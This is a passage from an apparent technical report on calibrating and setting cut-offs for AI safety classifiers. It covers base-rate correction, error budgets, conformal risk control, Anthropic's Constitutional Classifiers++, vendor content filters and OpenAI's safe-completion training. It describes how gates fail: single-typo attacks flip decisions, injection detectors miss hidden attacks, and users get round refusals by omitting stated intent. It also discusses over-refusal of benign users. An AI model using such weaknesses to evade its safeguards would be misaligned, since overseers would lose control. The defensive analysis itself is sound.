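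Averages can also hide large errors that cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. In the audit, one version of Laya had a calibration error of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Another version did slightly worse at a threshold of 0.99 after temperature scaling, though the difference came from only a few errors.

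An operator should therefore check the requests whose calibrated probability lies near each threshold, for example between 0.005 and 0.02, and count how many are harmful. This takes many labels. Under the audit's formula, an operator who starts with no view about the rate needs 286 labelled requests from such a group, none harmful, to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1/96. If the true rate is 0.5%, 286 requests will include no harmful ones only about a quarter of the time, so the operator will usually need many more. For the lower threshold of 1/996, which applied when a harmful answer had a loss of 1,000, the minimum is nearly 3,000.

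Unflagged requests are even harder to check. In the earlier example, 10 of the 98,911 unflagged requests were harmful, so labelling a random sample of 5,000 would turn up about 0.5 harmful requests on average.

Small samples also lead operators to set cut-offs too low. The audit examines gates that are meant to reach a target accuracy, such as 95%, on the cases they decide without human review. One method picks the lowest cut-off that reached the target on the calibration sample. In 147 of 190 evaluations, it missed the target on more than 5% of the samples. A second method also requires statistical confidence that the target has been met. It stayed within the 5% limit in all 190 evaluations but sent more cases to people.

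### Correcting for the base rate

Because harmful requests are so rare, developers often calibrate on a collection in which they are common, such as half real traffic and half attacks written by testers. The resulting probabilities are right for that collection and much too high for ordinary traffic. The correction multiplies the odds by a ratio:

corrected odds = odds from the classifier × (odds of harm in the traffic) / (odds of harm in the calibration data)

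A score of 0.99, calibrated on data that is half harmful, corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The odds of harm are 1 to 1 in the calibration data, but 1 to 999 in traffic where one request in a thousand is harmful. Multiplying the score's odds by 1/999 corrects for this difference and gives odds of 99/999, so the probability of harm, p, is 99/1,098, or about 0.09.

The gate should redirect this request under the worked example's losses, which give thresholds of 1/96 and 0.375. Redirecting has an expected loss of 1.36, compared with 3.64 for refusing and 9.02 for complying. A gate that used 0.99 as p would have refused. The next table repeats the calculation for other scores.

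| Score on half-harmful data | p when 1 in 1,000 is harmful | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | Comply |
| 0.90 | 0.009 | Comply |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | Redirect |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | Refuse |

An operator can also leave the scores alone and convert the thresholds. On the half-harmful scale, the lower threshold becomes 0.913 and the upper one 0.9983. The decision to refuse therefore depends on distinguishing a score of 0.99 from one of 0.999. There is little calibration data in that range, and rounding to two decimals would give scores just above and just below the upper threshold the same value.

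The estimate of the base rate doesn't need to be very precise. If an operator labels 10,000 random requests and finds 10 harmful ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.18%. For the request with a score of 0.99, p is then between about 0.05 and 0.15, and redirecting is the best action across that whole range.

The formula assumes that only the mix of harmful and benign requests has changed, and that each kind still gets the same distribution of scores as in the calibration data. This fails if the benign half of the calibration data consists of easy cases such as recipes and homework, while the real traffic includes questions from toxicologists. Those questions will get high scores more often than the benign calibration examples did, so the corrected p will still be too high.

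Some methods estimate the new base rate from unlabelled scores, which would save a lot of labelling. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested one on language models that judge whether an answer is correct. The method improved the probabilities when only the mix of right and wrong answers was artificially changed, but when a judge was moved to a different kind of task, it made the probabilities worse on average and in 49% of cases. Derner's attempt on robot instructions also failed, so a random labelled sample is the safer choice.

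The correction also shows that flags from some detectors are weak evidence of an attack. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, Jev caught 12.5% of attacks at a cut-off that flagged 1% of benign inputs, so its flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 12.5. With a base rate of 0.1% and the losses in the worked example, a flag must multiply the odds by about 10.5 to justify redirecting, and Jev's is just enough. At the same false-positive rate, GPT-5.5 caught 8.4% of attacks, which is too few, and the larger Prompt Guard caught 1.2%, so its flag is almost no evidence of an attack. These test sets included benign prompts chosen to look like attacks, so the detectors may do better on ordinary traffic.

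### Evidence about the person or organisation

The base rate of harmful requests differs between groups of users, so evidence about who is asking changes the prior odds. The classifier's evidence from the text multiplies those odds as before. The decision can therefore change even though the loss table stays the same. The base rates in the next table are invented, and the scores again come from data in which half the examples are harmful.

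| User | Base rate | p at score 0.99 | Action | p at score 0.999 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified professional | 1 in 20,000 | 0.005 | Comply | 0.048 | Redirect |
| General user | 1 in 1,000 | 0.090 | Redirect | 0.500 | Refuse |
| Account with earlier violations | 1 in 50 | 0.669 | Refuse | 0.953 | Refuse |

Verification makes the gate more permissive without switching it off. Verification must reduce the prior odds by a factor of at least 9.4 to move a request with a score of 0.99 from redirection to a full answer. A company can ask whether its checks achieve that, given that people can borrow or steal accounts. Merely stating a profession in the chat barely changes the odds.

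A high score may also be weaker evidence of harm when the user is an expert. Virologists, for example, ask many more legitimate questions that a classifier scores as dangerous than the general public does. An operator with enough labels for such a group should fit it a separate map from scores to probabilities. But if the classifier's input already includes the user's verified status, adjusting the odds for that status would count the same evidence twice.

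The arithmetic would work equally well with a user's nationality or native language if these correlated with misuse. Many people would consider that unfair to the vast majority who mean no harm, even if the probability is calibrated. An operator has to decide which evidence the gate may use before calculating any odds.

### Asking a language model for its confidence

Language models do not report their confidence reliably, so asking a model how confident it is, or telling it the losses and letting it choose, is not a reliable substitute for these steps. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found models overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, and proved that a consistent bias in either direction raises the expected loss. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a model's confidence predicted whether it would give its answer or say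 "I don't know" better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

Two further studies that Derner cites show that telling the model the losses does not solve the problem either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and explicitly instructing them to use their confidence made hardly any difference.

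Applying the threshold outside the model, to its stated confidence, worked better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, it raised all ten models' scores when penalties were high. But every score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The models were so overconfident that even the correct rule let through too many wrong answers.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, found that older models such as GPT-4o adjusted to stated penalties, but far too little. When a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so that refusing was always best, the models refused only 6% to 42% of difficult science questions. Offered the same choice as a gamble with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently do the arithmetic but did not apply it while also solving a problem. Using separate calls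 for the answer, the confidence and the decision helped considerably when errors were heavily penalized.

Derner's prompt with stated losses did fairly well, and Derner suggests that models may follow moderate losses better than extreme ones. The losses from misuse are extreme, so the results of Wang and colleagues are probably the better guide for a safety gate. All of these studies except Derner's concern a model's doubts about its own answers or predictions, so they give no direct evidence on how well a model can estimate the chance that a user has a harmful purpose.

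### Changes of domain, language and model

A map from scores to probabilities that fits today's traffic can fail when the traffic changes. Afrin and Shihab fitted maps for eight judge models on one kind of task, such as mathematics, and applied them to another, such as summarisation. Logistic maps made the probabilities worse than the raw scores in 34% of these transfers. A temperature fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task made them worse in 9%. Sixteen random requests are too few to recalibrate a safety gate, because they will almost never include a harmful one.

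Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled data alone unless it assumes something about what has changed. Two situations can produce identical requests and scores while the true probability is 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least 1/4 in one of them.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* shows that even a small change in the inputs can make a threshold miss its accuracy target. It chose cut-offs for Jev on English requests to guarantee 95% accuracy among the cases decided alone, then applied them to the same requests in 51 other languages and regional versions. Accuracy met the target in 8 of the 51. Jev's calibration error was 0.03 or less in all of them, but its accuracy on accepted cases in English was only 1.2 points above the target, so any larger drop meant missing it. A threshold derived from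 losses may hold up better under such a change, because it depends on the probabilities staying correct rather than on overall accuracy. However, a low average calibration error doesn't establish that the probabilities stay correct near the threshold.

Ordinary typing errors did similar damage. They lowered Jev's accuracy by only about one or two points on average, but its 95% guarantee failed in 9 of 12 noisy conditions. Deliberate errors were worse. In a fine-tuned version of Laya, a search for the most damaging single typo changed the decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Before the attack, the median probability for those decisions was 0.9999. People will look for such weaknesses in a gate, so a high probability on clean text does not protect against them.

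Calibration can change on a new subject. Jev's calibration error was 0.02 on Portuguese voice requests and 0.17 on financial tweets. Refitting Laya's temperature on labelled examples from each new subject kept its calibration error below 0.05.

For prompt injection, one cause, according to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), is that detectors respond to harmful-looking content rather than the structure of an attack, so they give low scores to injections hidden in harmless text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that guard models of the time were overconfident, especially under attack, and that their reliability varied with the model whose answers they were checking. An operator who replaces the main model should therefore recalibrate any classifier that reads its answers, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

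Redirecting uncertain cases does not necessarily make up for bad probabilities. Lan and colleagues combined each detector with GPT-5.5 as a reviewer. The share of missed attacks fell to 1% only when more than 91.8% of all inputs went to the reviewer, and at that point the system blocked over 40% of benign inputs. Part of this overblocking came from the reviewer, which they had set to miss as few attacks as possible. Attacks made up 88% of the data, so the review rate would be different in normal traffic.

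### Acting without a trustworthy probability

When there are too few labels, or the traffic is too new, to trust the mapping from scores to probabilities, a rough range for p may still be enough. In the worked example, redirecting is the best action across a wide middle band of p. For the request with a p of 0.09, it remains the best action even if the true odds are six times higher or nine times lower. An operator who knows only that p is between 0.02 and 0.3 therefore has enough information to choose redirecting.

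If the range includes a threshold, the operator can compare the average expected loss of each action. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.003 or 0.03. Redirecting has an expected loss of 1.01 in the first case and 1.12 in the second, while complying has 0.30 and 3.00. Redirecting has the lower average, at about 1.07 compared with 1.65 for complying.

Asking the classifier an easier question can also help. When models in the audit rated the truth of political claims on six levels from the wording alone, no cut-off achieved even 90% accuracy. With only two levels, true or false, the 100 most confident of 1,000 decisions were right at least 95% of the time. Similarly, a classifier may be unable to identify malicious users but able to identify requests for synthesis steps. The operator still has to guess what share of those requests is harmful, but others can see and challenge that guess.

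Better calibration can't help when the text doesn't contain the answer. The audit proves that no cut-off can raise accuracy above the limit set by the input. More information, such as the account's history, can raise that limit.

A score that isn't an accurate probability may still rank requests well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* uses uncalibrated scores to decide when to withhold a verdict on a scientific claim, and withholding the least confident verdicts substantially reduced the error rate. An operator with uncalibrated scores can set cut-offs by limiting how many errors of each kind the gate may make, but can't tell from the scores alone whether those cut-offs minimise the expected loss.

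## Setting cut-offs from an error budget or a severity level

Many operators can't confidently fill in a loss table, but they can say how many benign requests they are willing to block. Such a limit on one type of error is called an error budget. A cut-off set from an error budget still implies a ratio of losses, even if no one calculates it.

### Capping one error and minimising the other

Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes the goal as minimising one type of error while keeping the other below a chosen level, such as 5%. The operator of a safety gate can cap false positives to limit the nuisance to benign users, then catch as much harm as possible within that limit. Alternatively, the operator can cap false negatives to limit the harm that gets through, and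 block as few benign requests as that cap allows.

The best rule under such a cap comes from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) applies to a cap on false negatives. For each request, the gate computes how many times more likely a harmful request is to look like this one than a benign request is. It flags every request above a cut-off, which is set where the error rate just meets the cap. A loss table leads to a rule of the same form, with the cut-off set by the base rate and the losses. The two methods are so closely related that *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) solves budget problems with several classes by converting them into problems with losses.

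A gate with three actions needs two error budgets, each of which sets one cut-off. For example, an operator might decide to withhold a full answer from at most 1% of benign requests and to refuse at most 0.01% of them.

*Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data* (2022) argues that, especially with several classes, losses can be harder to interpret and choose than a bound on an error rate. A safety team can probably agree on an error budget, such as blocking no more than one benign chat in a thousand, more easily than it can agree that a harmful answer is 300 times as bad as a wrong block.

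### The loss ratio behind a flag rate

Suppose ten of a million exchanges are harmful, where an exchange is a request and its answer. A gate flags nine of the ten, along with 0.05% of the benign exchanges. If it blocks everything it flags, it blocks about 500 benign exchanges to stop nine harmful ones. This is worthwhile only if allowing one harmful exchange is worse than blocking about 56 benign ones (500/9 ≈ 55.6).

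With the losses from the earlier worked example, a harmful answer (100) is only 25 times as bad as a wrongful refusal (4). This gate would then be worse than no gate, because it would prevent a loss of 900 but cause a loss of 2,000. Redirecting the flagged exchanges would still be better than no gate, because it would prevent the same 900 and cause a loss of only 545 (500 from benign users and 45 from the redirected harmful requests). A flagged exchange has a p of 9/509, or about 0.018, which is inside the middle band (1/96 to 0.375), where redirecting has the lowest expected loss.

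The figure of 56 only compares this gate with having no gate. To find what the cut-off itself implies, the operator has to compare it with the next lower and next higher cut-offs. The next table shows this comparison with invented detection rates.

| Benign exchanges flagged | Wrong blocks | Harmful exchanges caught | Extra wrong blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025% | 250 | 8 | 31 |
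| 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 250 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 1,000 |

An operator who chooses 0.05% from these three options implicitly treats one harmful answer as being as bad as 250 to 1,000 wrong blocks. An operator who considers it as bad as 100 wrong blocks should choose 0.025%, where the net saving is worth 550 wrong blocks, compared with 400 at 0.05%. Relying on the average of 56 would have misled this operator, because the last few exchanges a gate flags are the least likely to be harmful.

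The implied ratio also depends on the base rate. The break-even ratio would fall from 56 to 5.6 if harmful exchanges were ten times as common, and rise to 556 if they were ten times as rare. Suppose a company allows the same 0.05% for fraud and for biological weapons, and its classifiers catch the same share of both. If fraud requests are a thousand times as common, the company has implicitly treated an answer about weapons as a thousand times as bad as one about fraud, a ratio that nobody there chose and that may even be too low.

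### How Anthropic set the cut-offs for Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers++, a system meant to stop AI models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of the designs they tested, they set the cut-off so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. This let them compare how hard the designs were to break at the same refusal rate, which is the Neyman-Pearson approach applied to choosing a classifier.

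In one two-stage design, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from their own adversarial testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The system therefore has a budget for false positives at the second stage and, in effect, one for false negatives at the first. This makes sense because a harmful exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the stronger classifier, while a false alarm at the first stage only uses some computing power.

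The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. In a one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then decided those cases using a weighted average of the probe's score and the stronger classifier's. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a reported 0.38% for the 2025 version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports this as an 87% drop.

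Not all of that fall came from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the last-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, as the next table shows.

| System | Refused in production | Compute relative to last generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 0.038% | 150% | 0.0089 |
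| Two stages | 0.036% | 28% | 0.0088 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 3.5% | 0.0051 |

The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Its main advantage is that it uses far less computing power. It also had the fewest vulnerabilities per query, though that rate is based on a single discovery.

A budget applies only to the data on which the operator measures it. The first three systems used cut-offs corresponding to 0.1% on WildChat but refused 0.036% to 0.073% of real traffic. An operator who had promised customers a rate of 0.1% could have been stricter with benign users than necessary or more permissive than planned, depending on how live traffic differed from the public data.

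The 0.05% is also a share of all exchanges, including harmful ones. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is nearly the same if harmful exchanges are much rarer than flags. In the example above, harmful exchanges make up 9 of the 509 flags. If they made up half, the refusal rate on harmless queries would be about 0.025%.

### Escalation compared with the middle band

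Escalation and the middle band both apply to uncertain cases, but they affect users very differently. Out of a million exchanges, the final system escalates about 55,000 and refuses about 500, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges get a full answer. Sending all 55,000 to a weaker model would have affected 110 times as many exchanges as the system refuses.

The threshold formula explains why the first stage can escalate requests at a very low p. Suppose redirecting a benign request has a loss of 1, a harmful answer has a loss of 100, and a second check has a loss of 0.001 and prevents 90% of the loss from a harmful answer. Ignoring the second stage's own false positives, the gate should escalate whenever p is above 0.001/(0.001 + 90), or about one in 90,000. A p that low would not justify giving users worse answers.

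Escalation also only postpones the final decision. After the second check, the system has better information, but it can only let the exchange continue or block it. An operator could also redirect exchanges with intermediate second-stage scores, much as Anthropic later sent flagged biology questions on Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model.

### What a finite sample can guarantee

A cut-off that just meets a target on a labelled sample can easily miss it on new data, as the earlier results on typed decision models showed. The review *Imbalanced classification* (2020) describes an algorithm that ranks the scores in the sample and chooses a cut-off that, with high probability, keeps the true error rate below a set cap.

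Suppose the operator has 100 labelled harmful requests and wants to be 95% sure that the cut-off misses no more than 5% of harmful requests overall. The cut-off can then miss at most one of the 100. With fewer than 59 examples, even a cut-off that misses none of them does not give this assurance.

Verifying a 0.1% cap on errors requires at least 2,995 examples of the relevant class. Any busy service can label that many benign requests, but few have that many confirmed harmful ones. Caps on false positives are therefore much easier to verify than caps on missed harm, which may be one reason companies publish false-positive caps.

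Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee and needs fewer examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the most permissive setting that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × average loss in the sample + B/(n + 1) ≤ cap

where n is the number of labelled examples and B is the largest possible loss. The second term allows for the worst result on the next, unseen example. For missed harmful requests, each miss has a loss of 1, so the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ cap. With 100 examples and a 5% cap, the cut-off may miss four, and 19 examples are enough to use the method.

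The method also handles graded losses, which are necessary for a gate with three actions. An operator could assign a loss of 1 to a full answer to a harmful request, 0.2 to a weaker model's answer and 0 to a refusal. If the operator moves the two cut-offs together as a single setting, the same formula caps the average harm from all three actions.

The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next request is no higher than the cap. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit that this expectation averages over the calibration sample as well as the new request, so a cut-off set from one particular sample can have an expected loss above the cap. If the cut-off misses four of 100 examples, there is about a 44% chance that its true miss rate is above 5%. An operator who calibrates once and then runs the gate for a year should prefer the stricter method, which allows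 only one miss.

Conformal risk control assumes that the loss has an upper limit and never rises as the gate becomes stricter. It also assumes that the calibration examples and the new request are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter.

Making a gate stricter never increases missed harm, but it can increase the total loss in a loss table because the gate blocks more benign users. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, their method can produce an expected loss close to the maximum, whatever the cap. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to stable methods, which are roughly those whose result hardly changes when one more example is added.

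Exchangeability is a bigger problem for safety gates, since the people they are meant to stop change their behaviour. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a shift in the data can raise the expected loss above the cap by up to B, the largest possible loss, times the sum of the distances between each calibration example's distribution and the new one's. With 100 examples, each at a distance of 0.01, a 5% cap on the miss rate becomes a bound of 105%, which guarantees nothing. They also give a corrected method for when the operator knows how the data have shifted, but operators rarely know this about misuse.

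Operators also need to check which cases an error budget is averaged over. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate budget for each kind of field in an agent's tool calls. It counts a loss when the system allows a field that an attack has changed, and averages losses over all fields of that kind, including untouched ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) caps the average error among released answers. Both can work when errors are common, but if only 0.1% of cases are harmful, a gate could meet a 1% cap of either kind by allowing everything. A cap on missed harm should therefore be set as a share of harmful requests.

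Some classifiers return only a yes or a no, so there is no score on which to set a cut-off. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, instead search over the instructions given to a language model that acts as the classifier. They keep only the sets of instructions that they can show, with 90% confidence, have a miss rate below the cap, and then choose the set that lets through the most benign inputs. On fresh test data, every certified set stayed within its cap, although the caps were loose and allowed 10% to 30% of attacks to be missed.

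With GPT-4o-mini as the classifier on one prompt-injection dataset, raising the cap from 10% to 20% increased the share of benign inputs allowed from 58% to 86% and the measured miss rate from 2% to 11%. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the looser cap would allow about 280,000 more benign inputs and 90 more attacks per million inputs. An operator who kept the 10% cap would therefore be treating a missed attack as at least 3,100 times as bad as a wrong block. Jawad and colleagues warn that the guarantee can fail if the mix of attacks, the users or the classifier changes, and that it doesn't cover people who adapt to the gate.

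### A budget for each prompt

*Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) applies a risk cap to the choice among several possible answers to one prompt. One answer is a safe fallback, such as a refusal. Each of the others has one score for how much more helpful it is than the fallback and another for how much riskier it is. The method sets the probability of giving each answer to maximise average helpfulness while keeping the average extra risk at or below the cap, T.

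Suppose that a full answer has a helpfulness of 10 and a risk of 0.4, a partial answer has 6 and 0.1, and the fallback has 0 for both. If T is 0.2, the best policy gives the full answer a third of the time and the partial answer otherwise. Its average risk is 0.2 and its average helpfulness is about 7.3. A filter that rejected every answer with a risk above 0.2 would always give the partial answer, for a helpfulness of 6.

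Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tested this on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions with 16 ready-made responses to each. Their method and the fixed cut-offs used the same risk scores from a separate safety classifier. Their method chose a response that people had labelled safe on 419 of the instructions, compared with 338 for the best fixed cut-off. The gain came from responses the classifier was unsure about. Every instruction in the set is unsafe, so this comparison doesn't show how the method treats benign users, but in a separate test they found no increase in refusals on ordinary requests.

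The theoretical guarantee depends on the accuracy of the risk scores. If every score is within ε of the true value, lowering the cap from T to T − 2ε keeps the true extra risk below T. The margin is 2ε because the answer's score and the fallback's score can each be off by ε. But nobody knows ε for a new prompt, and inaccurate scores did cause failures. When the smallest model scored its own candidate responses, the method chose harmful ones 41.5% of the time, more often than any of the six alternatives.

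Randomising also has drawbacks. Two people with the same question can get different answers, and someone who gets the partial answer can ask again. For operators who want consistent behaviour, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh suggest always choosing the answer with the highest probability, but this can push the risk above the cap. If T were 0.3 in the example above, the full answer would have a probability of two thirds, so the system would always give it and the risk would be 0.4.

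A cap on each prompt also implies a different trade-off for each prompt. In the example, the full answer adds 4 units of helpfulness and 0.3 of risk, or 13.3 units of helpfulness per unit of risk. On a second prompt whose partial answer had a helpfulness of 9, the ratio would be only 3.3. An operator could get more help for the same total risk by allowing less risk on the second prompt and more on the first. A loss table does this automatically, because it weighs risk against helpfulness at the same rate on every prompt.

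### Filters whose cut-offs developers choose

Google and Microsoft let developers who build on their models choose the level at which a filter blocks content. The next table lists the choices in their 2026 documentation. Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for developers, now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

| Filter | Blocks on | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Probability | Block high only, medium and above, or low and above; off | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later |
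| Vertex AI, through the API | Probability alone, or probability and severity | The same, plus scores without blocking | Off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards |
| Vertex AI, through the web console | Probability | Block high only, medium and above, or low and above; off | Off |
| Microsoft | Severity | Flag high only, medium and above, or low and above; off with approval | Medium and above |

The Gemini API has a separate setting for each of five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. When a filter blocks something, the developer gets an error and none of the content. Google explains the default by saying the models are safe enough without these extra filters. It still blocks some material whatever the setting, such as content that endangers children. The settings also cover newer models, including one from the Gemini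 4 family listed in Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

Microsoft's filters use its Azure AI Content Safety classifiers to detect hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in both requests and answers. The text classifier rates severity from 0 to 7, and the filter settings group these ratings into safe, low, medium and high. By default, the filters block medium and high content and allow low content. Developers can also choose "annotate", which labels content without blocking it. Only customers Microsoft has approved can turn detection off.

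A filter that blocks on probability alone treats mild and catastrophic content in the same category alike. In the earlier table of losses, the two-action threshold was 0.091 for the wording of a scam email and 0.0010 for a step in making a pathogen, so no single level can suit both. In a sample output from Google's cloud guide, a probability score of 0.11 counts as "negligible", so a filter that uses only probability would let content with that score through even at the strictest level. That is reasonable for an insult, but if the score is even roughly a calibrated probability, 0.11 is about a hundred times the threshold for the pathogen step.

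A severity cut-off has the opposite weakness, because it ignores probability. A filter set to "medium" blocks text rated medium even if the rating is doubtful, and passes text rated low even if harm is nearly certain. Microsoft defines severity by the consequences of showing the content. This suits hate speech, where reading the text is itself harmful, much better than dual-use requests, where the harm depends on what the reader does next. The fireworks question contains no violent language, so a severity scale would probably give it a low rating whoever asked it.

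Vertex AI's combined method blocks content when either its probability score or its severity score reaches the chosen level, whereas an expected-loss calculation would multiply the two. Set to "high only", the method would block content with high severity and negligible probability but pass content with medium scores for both, even though the second may have the larger expected harm. Developers may also be unsure which method they are using, because the cloud guide gives the combined method as the default, while Google's *SafetySetting*, a reference page for the same service, says that the default uses the probability score.

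Microsoft's labels are easy to misread as well. A threshold of "low" is the strictest setting because it flags everything from low severity upwards, but Microsoft's overview labels it "least restrictive" and labels "high" "most restrictive". In its configuration guide, Microsoft repeats the confusion by advising developers to start restrictive by choosing higher severity thresholds, which would give them the most permissive filter. Testing a few borderline sentences at each level is a safer way to find out what a setting does.

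These filters either block content or let it pass, so a developer who wants a middle band for redirecting has to build one from the labels or scores. On Vertex AI, developers with access to a restricted setting called BLOCK_NONE can get both scores without any blocking. They could estimate how often content with each pair of scores is harmful in their own traffic, assign a loss to each severity level, and apply the thresholds themselves. They could do something similar with Microsoft's labels, but those give a severity level with no measure of how certain it is.

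### When to use a budget and when to use a loss table

A budget works better when something outside the gate fixes the limit. If a company's reviewers can check 500 exchanges a day, the gate should send them the 500 most suspicious ones, which requires only a good ranking. The implied loss ratio then helps the company decide whether to hire more reviewers. If another 100 reviews would find an average of 0.5 harmful exchanges, the company can compare the wages for those reviews with the harm they would prevent.

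Error budgets also suit promises to customers and regulators, who can check them without agreeing with the company about how bad any answer is. For example, they can label a sample of traffic to test a claim that a gate blocks less than 0.1% of benign traffic. When the scores are poorly calibrated or the team can't agree on the losses, a budget at least gives a cut-off that everyone can understand.

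A loss table is better than error budgets for choosing among three actions, because two budgets limit how many people the gate may redirect and refuse but don't show whether redirecting is worth having. It is also better when one company covers subjects with very different base rates and severities, because using the same budget for all of them would imply loss ratios that nobody intended. If harmful requests become ten times as common, a loss table makes the cut-off stricter, while a fixed false positive budget leaves it unchanged.

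An operator who has only a budget can still use the table as a check. They can label the exchanges just above and below the cut-off, calculate the number of wrong blocks per prevented harm among them, and ask the people responsible for the gate whether they would defend that ratio. The budget is too small if the cut-off implies that helping someone build a weapon is only 50 times as bad as blocking a student's homework question.

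## How OpenAI grades answers instead of requests

The cut-offs discussed so far all depend on how likely a request is to be harmful. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it made that guess matter less by introducing safe-completion training, which grades the safety of the model's answer. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the user's intent from the prompt. The model doesn't need to work out who is asking if its answer would be harmless whoever read it.

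### Meaningful facilitation

Under OpenAI's previous policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or came too close to asking. Yuan and colleagues consider this a suitable rule for the early GPT-4, but for a subject like virology, it left policy writers to choose between having the model refuse almost everything and risking giving dangerous details to people who hid their purpose.

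The new policy treats an answer as unsafe if it provides "meaningful facilitation", meaning it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all count. For example, someone who asks about the most effective methods of car thieves may get a broad overview of well-known methods but no instructions. The overview adds little to what a thief could find elsewhere, so c1, the loss from answering a harmful request, stays small.

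Grading answers still requires a judgment about the probability of harm. Detailed instructions for opening a locked car would help both thieves and locksmiths. Anyone who writes a policy against giving such instructions has to assume that thieves are common enough, and do enough damage, to justify the loss to locksmiths. The policy writer makes this judgment once for each kind of content, so no classifier has to make it for each request. That makes the rule easier to apply consistently, but a real locksmith gets no more help than anyone else.

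The policy makes one exception based on intent. If a user clearly states a wish to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse, even if the information is general enough to be allowed normally. The threshold rule gives the same result, because p is close to 1 and a refusal is very unlikely to turn away a benign user. However, the exception applies only to people who announce their plans, and anyone who has been refused once can leave the plan out the next time.

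### Two stages of training

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model by example. It builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written policies. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what makes an answer unsafe. The developers give a reasoning model the prompt and the specification, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model, also given the specification, filters out the unsafe answers. The developers then train on the remaining examples with the specification removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the policy.

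The instructions in this stage tell the model to choose among three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless
- a safe completion, which gives high-level guidance without operational detail, if the content is restricted but not forbidden
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a short reason and some constructive alternatives, if the model can't safely meet even part of the request

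The first is compliance and the second is a partial answer. The third is harder to classify because it depends on how useful the alternatives are. In one training example, a user asks whether they could pay for gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model declines, explains that this is illegal, and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This is effectively a refusal, although it doesn't sound like one. GPT-5's reply to the fireworks question is better described as redirection, because it includes a circuit template that a display technician could use.

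The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Two reward models each score a response from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for a borderline violation of low severity. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by offering relevant alternatives and a well-reasoned refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

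reward = h × s

In an example with invented scores, a fully helpful answer that clearly violates the policy receives 1 × 0 = 0. A bare refusal might receive 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and a refusal with good alternatives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. This discourages both unsafe answers and bare refusals. Because the scores are multiplied, more detail in a clearly unsafe answer doesn't raise the reward, as it would if the developers had added the scores together.

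### What the experiments found

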